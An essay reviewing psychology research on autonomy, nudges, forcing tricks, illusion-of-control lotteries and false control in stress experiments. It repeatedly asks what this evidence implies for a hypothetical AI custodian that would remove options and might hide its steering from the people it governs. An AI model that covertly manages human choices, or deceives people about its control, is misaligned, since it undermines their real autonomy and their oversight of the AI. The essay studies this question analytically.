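# Managed choices and the sense of autonomy: hidden steering, disclosed steering and discovery

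## What the sense of autonomy is and how a choice can be managed

The sense of autonomy is the feeling that one's choices are one's own and freely made. People can have it when they really are choosing freely, but also when someone else has arranged the options, steered the choice or fixed the result beforehand. Psychologists have studied this second case with card tricks, lotteries, cafeteria displays and nursing-home routines. A more speculative question is whether people would feel free if a very capable AI system took charge of human safety and let them choose only among harmless options. They could pick their meals, their work and the town they live in, but the system would already have removed every option that might seriously hurt them or anyone else.

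An AI custodian is an AI system with lasting power over people and the final say on which choices they get. None exists, but *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list of possible futures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technology, includes two versions. Under the "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The "Protector God" intervenes only in ways that "preserve our feeling of control of our own destiny", and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Nobody can test either scenario, so the evidence has to come from much smaller managed choices. That evidence is easy to misread because people use "feeling free" to describe several different feelings.

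### Autonomy as a psychological need

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan founded, counts autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs. The other two are competence (feeling able to do things well) and relatedness (feeling close to others). Because it treats autonomy as a need, the theory predicts that people fare worse without it, even if they do not particularly value it.

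Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, describe autonomous action as action with "a full sense of volition, endorsement, and choice". Its opposite is feeling pressured or compelled, and the pressure can come from a promised reward, a feared punishment or the person's own guilt. Endorsement is the most important part of this definition. The theory ranks people's reasons for acting by how far they have made those reasons their own. Acting for a reward ranks near the bottom, acting to escape guilt ranks a little higher, and acting because one thinks the thing worth doing ranks well above both. A person may therefore act autonomously without having any options, as when a woman pays a legally required tax that she considers fair. Having many options also doesn't guarantee autonomy, because a person may still choose out of guilt.

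Autonomy in this sense is therefore different from independence. Ryan and Deci allow that people can be autonomously dependent on a partner, and Bradshaw and Ryan (2026), in *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, also separate autonomy from freedom, individualism and "free will". So taking options away need not lower a person's autonomy if the person agrees to it. According to Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023), a deadline or a rule can feel less controlling when it comes with a reason, some choice, or an acknowledgement of how the person feels about it. They trace the underlying idea to the psychologist Richard de Charms, who contrasted feeling like the "origin" of one's behaviour with feeling like a "pawn". By this standard, someone who is managed openly could still be an origin. Someone who is managed in secret can endorse what she does, but she cannot endorse the arrangement because she does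 not know about it.

There is a lot of evidence that the feeling matters, but it is mostly correlational. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) pooled 881 samples with 443,556 people. When others supported the three needs, people reported much more satisfaction of those needs and much higher wellbeing, while the link with performance was small to moderate. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico surveyed 60 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies). One covered 36 samples and almost 13,000 people in East Asia and the West, and found a correlation of .46 between autonomy and wellbeing, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The type of culture made no difference. Another covered 17 studies of elderly people and found a correlation of −.27 between autonomy and depression, meaning that people with more autonomy tended to be less depressed. Ryan helped to found the theory, so this is not an independent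 review, and part of the correlation may arise because feeling well makes people feel freer.

A bigger problem with applying these numbers to managed choice is that researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people how free they feel. A person who has never noticed the management will give the same answers as a person whom nobody manages. Bradshaw and Ryan think a few such questions are often enough, but grant that the questions miss part of what the theory means by autonomy. The correlation of .46 is therefore good evidence that people who feel autonomous do better, but it doesn't show whether they would do as well if they felt autonomous but were not.

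One result in the survey even seems to favour the feeling of autonomy alone. Patall and colleagues had pooled 41 studies and found that having a choice made people modestly more interested in a task for its own sake (a correlation of .15). The effect was strongest when the choice had no bearing on the task, such as which colour of pen to use or which music to exercise to. It was weaker for effortful choices, such as those with important consequences. Ryan and colleagues suspect that the trivial choices raised people's sense of autonomy, perhaps by letting them express who they were, but they admit that the theory has no specific explanation. The result supports only limited conclusions, because the outcome was motivation on a particular task and the participants kept control of the rest of their lives.

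The sense of autonomy differs from both perceived control and actual autonomy. Perceived control is the belief that one's actions affect what happens. An airline passenger who boarded gladly has almost no control over the flight but need not feel any less autonomous, whereas a worker who expertly runs a machine under threat of dismissal has plenty of control but little autonomy. Actual autonomy, the philosopher's concern, depends on whether a person's own reasons and values govern what they do, however it feels to them. Psychologists' definitions sometimes seem to describe actual autonomy. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), an earlier paper from the theory's founders, takes the word literally as "regulation by the self". But feeling autonomous does not establish that a person is. Toida (2026) points out in *Forced Yet Free* that a person's report of having decided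 alone is no evidence that nobody influenced the decision. Toida also warns against assuming that every outside influence on the odds of a choice destroys agency, since hardly any human choice would then count as the chooser's own.

### Deciding, acting and causing

The sense of agency is the experience of being the source of a decision, an action or an outcome. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) distinguishes these as three levels. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a choice and committing to it, even if no movement follows ("I chose this option"). Action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling one's own movements. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing something in the world ("I made the light turn on").

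Usually all three go together, but one can be weak or missing while the others remain. A driver who turns left because she is following the navigation system is steering the car and getting herself to the destination, but she did not choose the turning, so only the decision level is weak. If she chooses the route and a driving assistant steers, she makes the decision but does not control the movement. If she chooses the back road to save time and drives it herself, but both roads lead into the same traffic jam, she has decided and acted. Her choice makes no difference to when she arrives, though she may well feel that it does until she reaches the jam.

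Researchers have studied these levels unevenly. Kong finds that most work concerns outcomes and describes the decision level as "almost absent" from current research. This gap matters because much steering happens at the decision level, where a person may press a button to carry out an intention that someone else formed. A popular laboratory measure, *intentional binding*, is of limited help. In this effect, people judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than the interval between two events they did not cause. Toida argues that because intentional binding concerns the link between action and result, it cannot by itself reveal whether the choice behind the action felt like the person's own.

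Even at the decision level, Toida separates "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". A driver who takes the route that her map highlights in blue can truthfully say the first two but not the third. Studies of managed choice differ in which of these they measure, so a finding that "autonomy survived" may mean only that people still felt they had decided.

Kong predicts that when people adopt an option that an AI has strongly suggested, they will feel less like the author of the decision, but their sense of causing the outcome will not change. Toida, writing about stage magic, starts from cases in which people feel like the author of a choice that someone else directed. Both papers are conceptual, and neither tests its claim. The two claims can both be true, because a strong suggestion is usually obvious to the person who receives it, while a magician's influence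 is hidden. Toida expects the feeling of authorship to be at risk when people recognise where the influence comes from, or when the influence is very strong.

### Ways to manage a choice

*Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. It is unavoidable, since every list has to start with something. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture meant to shift choices without banning options or changing their price much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The best-known nudge is the *default*, the option that applies unless the person picks another, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme and lets them opt out. *Disclosure* means telling people about the steering. A *disclosed nudge* comes with a message explaining that it is there and what it is meant to do. *After-the-fact disclosure*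 means telling people once they have already chosen.

A *managed choice* is one whose options, likely result or consequences another party has arranged in advance. Nudges are only some of the ways to produce one. The manager can also remove options before the chooser sees them, which is the custodian's main tool. This is not a nudge, so results from nudge trials, where every option stays open, can be applied to it only with caution. The manager can instead keep every option and preselect one, or steer attention to it by placing it where people look or reach first.

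Magicians use the word *forcing* for techniques that offer a spectator a choice while guiding them to a particular card or result. In the Position Force, a card's place on the table makes people more likely to take it. They can still choose another card, and they get whichever one they choose.

Other methods control the outcome of a choice rather than the choice itself. One is to give people something other than what they picked. Some people don't notice and go on to give reasons for a choice they never made, a phenomenon known as *choice blindness*. Another is to make every option lead to the same result. In the Criss-Cross Force, a spectator cuts the deck wherever they like, but the cut doesn't affect which card the magician finally shows. In *equivoque*, the magician waits until the spectator has pointed at an object, then says whether pointing meant "keep this one" or "put this one aside",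 whichever suits the plan.

According to Toida, such tricks leave the feeling intact because a good part of it is accurate. The spectator really does point, reach or cut the deck. This real agency supports the false belief that the spectator also brought about the result.

Two questions sort most of these cases: does the choice affect the outcome, and does the chooser know of the management?

| | The chooser does not know | The chooser knows |
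|---|---|---|
| **The choice affects the outcome** | A default without any notice; a shelf layout that favours one product; a menu that someone has quietly shortened | A disclosed nudge; a restaurant's set menu |
| **The choice does not affect the outcome** | The Criss-Cross Force; equivoque; an unnoticed swap | A public consultation that everyone knows comes after the decision |

The lower left cell contains the *illusory choice*, a choice that feels real but does not affect the outcome. Nudge trials belong to the upper row, so their results do not directly show how people react to finding themselves in the lower row.

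Neither question always has a yes-or-no answer. Whether a choice affects "the outcome" depends on which outcome one has in mind. A nursing-home resident who picks her curtains decides how her room looks but not whether she lives there. Similarly, the custodian's wards would have real influence over dinner but none over the limits. Knowledge also comes in degrees. Most people know generally that shops arrange their shelves to sell things, but far fewer could say what a particular shelf is meant to make them buy.

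People can also move from the left column to the right by discovering that a choice was managed, and the main questions about managed choice concern that move. The first is whether the sense of autonomy survives as long as the management goes unnoticed. The magicians' tricks suggest that it can, at least for a few minutes when the choice is of a playing card. The second is how often people notice. A feeling that depends on concealment can last only as long as the concealment does, and a custodian would have to keep that up for a lifetime. The third is how people react when they find out. They might not mind, or they might feel *reactance*, the unpleasant urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened or lost. The fourth is whether telling people in advance avoids that reaction. It would leave them nothing to discover, but it would also tell everyone, including those who would never have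 noticed, that somebody is steering them.

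## Experiments on chance: whether choosing makes people believe they are in control

Picking your own lottery ticket is a real choice, but it doesn't improve your odds. People who still expect to do better with a ticket they picked than with one they were given have an *illusion of control*, meaning they overestimate their chance of success because they chose or acted. This matters for managed choice because an AI custodian might offer its wards choices that give them no real power and rely on the act of choosing to make them feel powerful. The largest recent experiments suggest that choosing does not have this effect, although psychologists thought for decades that it did.

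### Langer's lotteries

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer reported six studies of people facing pure chance. In the best known, she sold $1 lottery tickets to 53 office workers. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player, and a matching card went into the box for the draw. Twenty-seven buyers picked their own card. The experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matching one that a chooser had picked, so the two groups held similar tickets.

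Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked the buyers how much they would sell their tickets back for. Choosers wanted $8.67 on average and non-choosers $1.96, according to a review by Clark and Wohl, *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (2021). Bar-Hillel and Neter's *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?* (1996) reports that ten choosers and five non-choosers at first refused to sell at all. The prize was $53, so each of the 53 tickets was worth $1 on average.

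In another of the studies, people did not choose their lottery numbers. Langer gave each person a three-digit number, either all at once or one digit a day for three days. She then offered to exchange their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who received one digit a day, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of those who received the whole number at once. Those who received one digit a day were also more confident of winning.

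Langer's explanation was that people carry habits from situations of skill into situations of chance. Bar-Hillel and Neter give the example of shoppers at a market, who can get better tomatoes by picking their own than by letting the vendor pick, so choosing usually helps. People also do better at skilled tasks when they are familiar with the materials, are involved in the task or have a weak opponent. Langer argued that when a game of chance contains these cues (choice, familiarity, involvement and competition), people become confident as if skill mattered. In one study, people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous opponent and felt surer of themselves against the nervous one, even though an opponent's nerves have no effect on which card turns up.

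### Why people hold on to a ticket

The resale prices are only indirect evidence for this explanation. A worker who demands $9 for a $1 ticket may think it unusually likely to win, or she may have picked her favourite player and want to keep the card. People also tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it (the *endowment effect*), and even the workers who did not choose asked for almost twice what they had paid. A seller may also dread seeing the ticket win after she has sold it.

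Bar-Hillel and Neter separated some of these reasons. They gave numbered tickets to 61 engineering students in Haifa and offered each an expensive chocolate truffle for swapping with a classmate. Although a swap could not reduce anyone's odds, 36 students refused. The experimenters also asked each student how likely their own ticket was to win compared with any other. Of the 36 who refused, 27 thought it equally likely, five thought it more likely and four thought it less likely. Most of them therefore kept a ticket that they did not believe was any better.

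In later experiments the researchers offered students a small bonus to swap their tickets, and about half did. When the researchers gave out pens instead and offered one shekel to swap a pen for an identical one, 157 of 173 students agreed. Ownership alone therefore did not explain the reluctance to swap tickets. In a further experiment, students had white tickets with two-digit numbers, and one student threw a die twice to decide the two digits of the winning number. Students could earn a shekel by exchanging their white ticket for a blue one. When the blue ticket had a different number, 17 of 32 accepted. When they could copy their old number onto it, so that the swap could not affect whether they won, 28 of 29 accepted.

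Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that people anticipate regret whenever two tickets could turn out differently. Their evidence for regret is weaker than their evidence against the idea that people think their own ticket has better odds. They varied whether students would find out that a ticket they had given away had won, and this made no consistent difference to how many swapped. Students' answers to a question about regret also didn't predict who would swap. Maimaran, in *To Trade or Not to Trade*, later found more direct support. In three studies, people exchanged tickets more readily when the tickets were hidden in envelopes or had unknown numbers, and they expected to regret those exchanges less.

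Beliefs about the odds may still play some part. In four studies by the psychologists Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich, people judged a ticket *more* likely to win if its owner had given it away, as Mind Hacks' *Why are people reluctant to exchange lottery tickets?* (2008) reports. They judged it likelier still when a win would have been more painful. Asked whether people really believe this, Risen and Gilovich answered "Yes and no", according to Improbable Research's *Lottery-ticket fate-tempting in Ithaca* (2010). Such a belief would make people reluctant to sell, but it is closer to a fear of tempting fate than to a sense of control.

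Any of these alternative explanations could hold even if the office workers did not think that picking a card improved their chances, but none rules out that they did. Bar-Hillel and Neter's students were given their tickets rather than choosing them, so the swaps cannot show why choosers asked for more than four times as much as non-choosers.

That difference has also proved hard to reproduce. According to the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Kühberger and three colleagues tried to repeat the lottery result in four experiments in 1995 and failed each time. Nichols, Stich and Leslie replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995) that they had obtained the effect themselves. They suggested that Americans might be more prone to it than Kühberger's presumably Austrian participants, but conceded that it was much harder to produce than psychologists had assumed.

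They also pointed to an experiment by the psychologist Camille Wortman that measured the sense of control directly. Participants put two marbles, each standing for a different prize, into a coffee can. Those who drew a marble themselves, without looking, felt they had more influence over its colour than those whose marble the experimenter drew. Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The deployment of personal luck*, found that having a choice made people feel luckier and think they were more likely to win. Langer's claim had some direct support, but testing it properly required large samples and questions about the odds themselves.

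### Seventeen experiments on choice alone

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, mostly online. They had expected to find the illusion, and they registered their plans in advance, which limits the selection of favourable results afterwards.

The researchers let some participants choose among equivalent options while a computer chose at random for the rest. To separate liking for an option from belief in its odds, they mostly used plain numbers or identical boxes instead of football players. They also asked participants about the chance of winning, or had them bet on it, rather than asking for a resale price. They kept the prizes small because earlier research suggested the illusion was stronger when little money was at stake. The table gives some of the results.

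| What participants chose or received | Measure | Choosers | Non-choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers from 1 to 6 | How likely they felt they were to win (1 to 9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| One number from 1 to 6 | Bet out of $0.50 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| One number, with the odds left unclear | Bet out of $0.50 | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| One of four identical-looking chocolates | Satisfaction after tasting (1 to 9) | 7.11 | 7.00 |
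| One number, each with a 35% chance | Bet out of $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| One number, with known chances from 10% to 60% | Bet out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| One of three identical boxes, one holding $1 | Estimated chance of winning | 35.6% | 32.1% |

In the first nine experiments, choosers were no more optimistic or satisfied than non-choosers, whether they picked their numbers before or after the computer had drawn the winner. To test whether the measures were too crude to detect an illusion, the researchers ran a lottery in which some numbers were better than others and participants knew which. Choosers then bet more, so the same measure did respond when choice gave people actual control.

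An apparent illusion remained in four experiments with boxes, where participants estimated their chance of winning as a percentage. Choosers' estimates were about two to three and a half percentage points higher than non-choosers'. Most people did not contribute to this gap, since 76% to 85% of participants in each experiment rated their own box exactly as chance would suggest.

Klusowski and colleagues argue that choosing did not create the remaining optimism. Suppose one person in five already believes that the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance of holding the prize and the outer boxes 25% each. Everyone else gives each box 33.3%. If people choose, all the believers take the middle box, and people give their own box an average chance of 36.7%. If a computer assigns the boxes, only a third of the believers get the middle one, and the average is 33.3%. Choosers look more optimistic even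 though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs.

The estimate for the box each person rates highest can distinguish the two explanations. If choosing inflates people's confidence, that estimate should be higher after a choice than before it. In the last two experiments, the researchers asked some participants for estimates before they had a box, some after they had chosen one and some after the computer had assigned one. The top estimates averaged 39.9% before, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after assignment in the first of these experiments, and 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6% in the second. Choosing did not raise the estimate in either experiment. Between a quarter and a third of participants rated the boxes unequally before anyone had picked, although the instructions said every box had the same chance.

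This last step has a weakness: choosers in those two experiments were not significantly more optimistic about their own box than non-choosers, so there was hardly any gap to explain. The four earlier experiments, where the gap did appear, partly address this. Choosers' top estimates were no higher than non-choosers' there either, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The main later test, *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024), supports them. It repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 Americans. Among participants who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2% of those assigned one by the computer and 20.7% of those who did not have one yet. When choosers were compared with people assigned a box, the data were 50 times more likely if choosing had no effect than if it had one. When choosers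 were compared with people who had no box yet, the data were 22 times more likely if choosing had no effect.

Monson and colleagues also found that superstition strongly predicted who gave unequal estimates. They measured it by agreement with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny", which concern fate and need no action by the believer. People with more symptoms of problem gambling were also more likely to rate the boxes unequally, but having gambled in the past year made no difference. Choosing lets a superstitious person act on a hunch, so it may reveal such beliefs without producing them.

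Clark and Wohl, who wrote before this test, accept that choosing by itself "changes very little", but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues have attacked a straw man. Lottery players often choose family birthdays, or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think these are less likely to come up. In Clark and Wohl's view, choice was only ever one of several things that could strengthen an almost magical belief that there is more to a game than chance. This is a fair defence of Langer's wider theory, since the new experiments did not test competition, familiarity or longer involvement, but it does not support the narrower claim that textbooks took from her lottery, that being allowed to choose is enough to make people expect better odds.

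### Early wins

Success may do more than choice to make people feel in control. In another 1975 study, Langer and Jane Roth asked people to call 30 coin tosses and fixed the results so that everyone was right exactly 15 times. One group won seven of the first ten tosses and three of the last ten, a second had the reverse pattern, and a third had wins spread throughout. The early winners rated their ability to predict the tosses highest.

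In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the study online with 289 people, using the same sequences and an animated coin. Early winners again rated themselves higher than late winners on some questions. They remembered getting about one and a half more calls right out of 30, and they expected to get nearly six more right in the next 100. On a combined score, which the researchers added after seeing the data, the groups differed by 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). An earlier analysis of four small studies had estimated the effect at 0.89. Only one of the five separate questions, the one about past calls, passed the researchers' strict test of significance, and the answers to it depend on memory as much as on a sense of control.

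Eben and colleagues suspect that the online setting weakened the effect. In the original study, the experimenter tossed a real coin in front of participants, who may have thought they could pick up cues from the throw. Online, people could more easily assume that a program was producing random results. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a second study by Eben's team that again found higher ratings among early winners. But *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which people felt most in control when their rate of success rose over time.

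Frequent success also appears to make people feel more in control. The same paper cites older experiments in which people pressed a button and judged how far it controlled a light. The more often the light came on, the more control they reported, even when the button had no effect. ScienceBlog describes experiments with fair coins, led by Russell Roberts of the University of Chicago, in which winning made people more optimistic about later flips even though they understood that the results were random. This optimism is not necessarily a belief in control, since a person can expect to win because she feels lucky. But if a custodian reliably gave people what they wanted, they might credit their own choices, even if those choices had no effect. A single lottery draw cannot test this, because it ends before the person has any success to learn from.

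### Valuing a choice without believing in its power

People can care about a choice without overestimating its effect. Most of the students who refused to swap tickets in Bar-Hillel and Neter's experiments knew that their ticket was no better than the others. According to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016), people will even pay to pick their own lottery numbers. Some may falsely believe in lucky numbers, but a mother who always plays her daughter's birthday may simply enjoy doing so.

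People do not always prefer to choose. In one of their chocolate experiments, Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people decide whether to choose a chocolate themselves or receive one at random. The chocolates looked identical, so participants had no basis for choosing, and 69% preferred to receive one at random. The researchers conclude that choice is valuable because it lets people get what they want.

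A custodian therefore could not count on empty choices to persuade people that they were in control. When experimenters told participants honestly that all the options were equal, most believed it, and choosing did not change their minds. To make people overestimate how much their choices mattered, the custodian would probably have to mislead them about the options or rely on a long run of good results to give them that impression.

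Being honest about a choice need not make it worthless. The experiments measured expected odds, bets and satisfaction, which bear on perceived control, but not whether people felt that the choice was their own. Someone can know that her pick will not improve her chances and still feel that she made it freely, so her sense of autonomy may not depend on an illusion of control.

Choosing a lottery ticket cannot improve a person's odds, but which ticket she holds still determines whether she wins. When Bar-Hillel and Neter's students could keep their number, so that swapping tickets could not affect the result, nearly all of them gave up the old ticket for a shekel. The experiment was small, and the students had not picked their original tickets, but it suggests that people who accept a choice that cannot improve their odds may care much less about one whose options all lead to the same result.

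## Experiments on whether false or trivial control does people good

Experimenters can give people a false belief in control by telling them that they have it, whereas choosing a lottery ticket rarely convinces people that their odds have improved. Psychologists have used this method in experiments with electric shocks and with air that brings on panic, to test whether the belief alone makes an unpleasant experience easier to bear. Others have offered real but trivial choices, such as the colour of a ball, to test whether these make people more motivated or better at learning. If either method worked reliably, an AI custodian could improve its wards' lives with choices that decided nothing important. The stress experiments offer some support for this, although they are old and small. Trivial choices seem to raise motivation modestly and to do little or nothing for learning.

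### Shocks, noise and carbon dioxide

In 1970 Geer, Davison and Gatchel gave 40 people six-second electric shocks and asked them to react as soon as each one began. After ten trials, the researchers told half the participants that faster reactions would now shorten the shocks. They told the other half only that the shocks would be shorter. In fact everyone then received three-second shocks, however fast they reacted.

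The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common sign of arousal. People who thought they controlled the shocks reacted less strongly when a shock began and had fewer spontaneous rises in conductance. Both groups received the same shocks and expected them to get shorter, so the shocks themselves cannot explain the difference. Attention might explain part of it, since people who thought their speed mattered had more reason to concentrate on reacting, which may have distracted them from the pain. Knowing what to expect might also calm people, because someone who controls a stressor usually knows when it will end. Geer and Maisel (1972) later studied this problem in *Evaluating the effects of the prediction-control confound*.

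Squash Magazine retells an experiment by David Glass and Jerome Singer in which students worked while a very loud recording of a jet aircraft played now and then in the next room. An assistant apologised for the noise and told half the students that nothing could be done about it. The assistant told the other half that they could control it with a switch if it really bothered them, though the experimenters preferred them not to. Almost nobody pressed the switch, so both groups heard the same noise, but the students without a switch worked more slowly and made more mistakes.

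Uncontrollable noise harmed people mostly after it stopped. *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating* (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004) reports Glass and Singer's finding that people adapted quickly to the noise, which only briefly disturbed their skin responses and thinking. Once it was over, they tolerated less frustration, gave up sooner and performed worse. People who seem to have got used to a lack of control may therefore still be affected by it. *Sense of control and noise sensitivity affect frustration from interfering noise* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also linked people's sense of control to how much a noise frustrated them.

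In 1989 the psychologists Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow tested the effect of false control on 20 patients with panic disorder. The patients breathed air containing 5.5% carbon dioxide for 15 minutes, which often makes people with this disorder panic. The experimenters told all of them that they could reduce the gas by turning a dial on the chair whenever a light in front of them was on. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial did nothing, but the patients who believed they could use it panicked less.

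This comparison may overstate how much the false control helped. The patients without the light had heard about a dial and then spent 15 minutes unable to use it, and waiting for a light that never came may have made them worse. Glass and Singer's students without a switch had likewise just heard that nobody could help them. A third group that had never heard of any control would have shown how much of each difference came from comfort and how much from disappointment.

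The benefit did not appear in a later experiment. In it, 37 panic patients and 16 healthy volunteers watched one of three videos before breathing 5% and then 7% carbon dioxide, for 20 minutes each. One video gave basic instructions, another reassured viewers that the procedure was safe, and the third explained how to use a dial that actually reduced the gas. Raters who did not know which video each person had seen judged who had panicked. The patients panicked at similar rates whichever video they watched, and none of the healthy volunteers panicked. At the lower dose, reassured patients felt less breathless than those given basic instructions. The dial made no detectable difference to breathlessness or anxiety.

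The later team used a working dial, so they did not repeat the 1989 experiment exactly. They also had only about a dozen patients for each video, and calculated that they had a 53% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected. Their result does not overturn the 1989 finding but makes it less secure, particularly because their use of video and uninformed raters left less room for the experimenters' hopes to influence the patients.

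### Why an unused switch might help

*Controllability and human stress*, a theoretical paper from 1979, offers a reason why people might benefit from a control they never use. According to its "minimax" hypothesis, people who control an unpleasant event believe that relief depends on their own response, which they regard as a stable cause. They can therefore count on keeping the worst possible danger to a minimum. People without control have no such guarantee, even if relief usually comes. A student with a switch can put up with the jet engine because she knows she would turn it off before it became unbearable.

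If this is right, the comfort comes from trusting the control, and it should disappear when someone presses the switch and the noise continues. The experiments hardly tested this. Geer and colleagues' participants reacted to the shocks and got shorter ones, as the researchers had promised. Glass and Singer's students didn't press the switch. Only the carbon dioxide experiment gave participants a control they could use and find didn't work, and a frightened patient who turned the dial might not have been able to tell whether the air had changed.

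A custodian that copied the shock experiment would have to ensure that good results followed almost every attempt to bring them about, for life rather than for one session. Under the minimax hypothesis, people might also be calm without any control, real or false, if they came to regard the custodian as just as dependable as their own actions. The reassurance video was a small step toward this, though it only eased the patients' breathlessness and did not prevent panic.

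*Sense of control buffers against stress* provides newer and larger-scale evidence that feeling in control helps people cope with stress. In two online studies with 768 adults, people's sense of control was related to their stress and to symptoms of mental ill health. In a group of 295, the researchers used a task to raise some people's feeling of control and found that this protected them against a later stressor. But the researchers had not fully separated control from how often people won rewards, according to the journal's assessment, so winning itself may have made the difference, as in the coin-toss experiments.

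### Trivial choices and motivation

A trivial choice need not involve deception. A pupil who picks a green pen gets it, but the pen makes no difference to what she learns. Experiments on such choices mostly measure *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake. In a typical experiment from 1978, Zuckerman and colleagues let some students choose three puzzles out of six and assigned each of the others three puzzles that a chooser had picked. This pairing, called *yoking*, ensures that choosers do not simply end up with better tasks. During a free period afterwards, the choosers spent more time on puzzles than the others.

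*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) is a meta-analysis of experiments of this kind from the United States and Canada. Ryan and colleagues took their finding about trivial choices from it. The table gives the difference in motivation, in standard deviations, between people with and without a choice.

| Kind of experiment | Samples | Average effect |
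|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 46 | 0.30 |
| Choice irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a pen | 8 | 0.59 |
| Choice between versions of a task | 8 | 0.27 |
| Choice about how to do the task | 9 | 0.24 |
| Choice between activities | 11 | 0.16 |
| Experimenter pressed one option or made it more attractive | 10 | 0.20 |
| Participants also received a reward they had not chosen | 5 | −0.01 |

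The figure of 0.59 for irrelevant choices comes from eight samples with fewer than 400 people in all. In one, 34 people took an aerobics class. Some had rated music beforehand, and the experimenter told them the class music would reflect their own and other participants' preferences. The rest heard the same music without having had a say. Those who had rated music reported much more interest and enjoyment, a difference of 0.98, although each person had only a small influence on the playlist.

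It is still unclear whether the triviality of the choices caused the larger effect. Patall and colleagues found that irrelevant choices had a reliably larger effect only when they assumed that all studies of a given kind measured the same effect. When they allowed the true effect to vary from study to study, the differences between kinds of choice could have been due to chance. Experiments with irrelevant choices also tended to use yoking and to offer several choices in a row, and both features were associated with larger effects.

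Patall and colleagues offered several explanations in case the pattern is real. One was that every decision uses up some of a limited store of self-control, so easy choices provide a feeling of autonomy while using little of that store. Later evidence has weakened this explanation. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) recount in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* that many laboratories jointly tested this "ego depletion" with 2,141 participants and found an effect close to zero.

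Another explanation is that the people who did not get to choose may have lost interest because someone imposed a pointless detail on them, which would make the choosers look motivated by comparison. A teacher who assigns an essay topic probably has a reason, but one who insists on a blue pen just seems bossy. In that case, letting people decide trivial things would avoid annoying them without giving them much sense of autonomy.

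Other results in the meta-analysis also suggest that choosers benefit partly from not having been refused a choice. Choosers were 0.43 standard deviations more motivated than people whom the experimenter had explicitly denied a choice, but only 0.28 more than people who had simply received a task. The difference was also larger when non-choosers knew what the alternatives were (0.36) than when they did not (0.24). These comparisons again depended on the assumption of one identical effect. Patall and colleagues wondered whether a lack of choice lowers motivation only when people notice it, and advised keeping people's attention off the controlling features of a situation when choice is impossible.

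A custodian that removed dangerous options before anyone saw them would be following this advice on a vast scale. But the experiments hid things like other puzzles or reading passages, and they did not follow people who later discovered what they had missed. Someone who never learns that another puzzle existed has lost very little, so the fact that she stays just as enthusiastic is weak evidence about people who have lost whole careers or ways of life.

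Ten samples came closer to managed choice, because the experimenters needed people to pick a particular option. In one experiment, they told participants that few people had chosen a comedy tape and that it would really help if they did, though the decision was entirely theirs. In another, they sat children in front of a drawing game and said that, since they were already there, they could just play that one. Motivation still rose by 0.20, compared with 0.37 in yoked experiments. Patall and colleagues think the pressure weakened the sense of a true choice, which is plausible, but experiments with neither pressure nor yoking had an effect of 0.23, so the difference may come from the studies' designs. Nudged choices still seemed to motivate people, at least when the nudge was gentle and the stakes were low.

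Rewards seemed to do more damage to the effect of choice on motivation. Choice made no difference when participants received a reward they had not chosen. When they chose the reward itself, the effect was 0.35, the same as with no reward. Self-determination theory predicts this, because people can experience a reward as an attempt to control them. Each of the two reward figures comes from only five samples, but they give a custodian some reason not to pay people for choosing sensibly.

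Choosing for oneself is not always the most motivating option, either. Patall and colleagues describe experiments by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in which white American children did best when they made their own choices, while Asian American children did best when someone they trusted chose for them. A later study in China found that pupils who were not close to their mothers or teachers enjoyed a task more when they chose it themselves, but pupils who were close to their mothers did not. The child's relationship with the person choosing seems to matter, and an average over all experiments hides this.

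### The colour of a golf ball

Researchers who study how people learn movements made an even stronger claim for trivial choices. They had noticed that people seemed to learn better when they controlled some part of their practice. In 1997, for example, Janelle and colleagues asked people to throw tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. In later throws, those who had chosen when to receive video feedback were more accurate than those who had received it on someone else's schedule. The advantage might have had nothing to do with autonomy, because people could ask for feedback when it was most useful.

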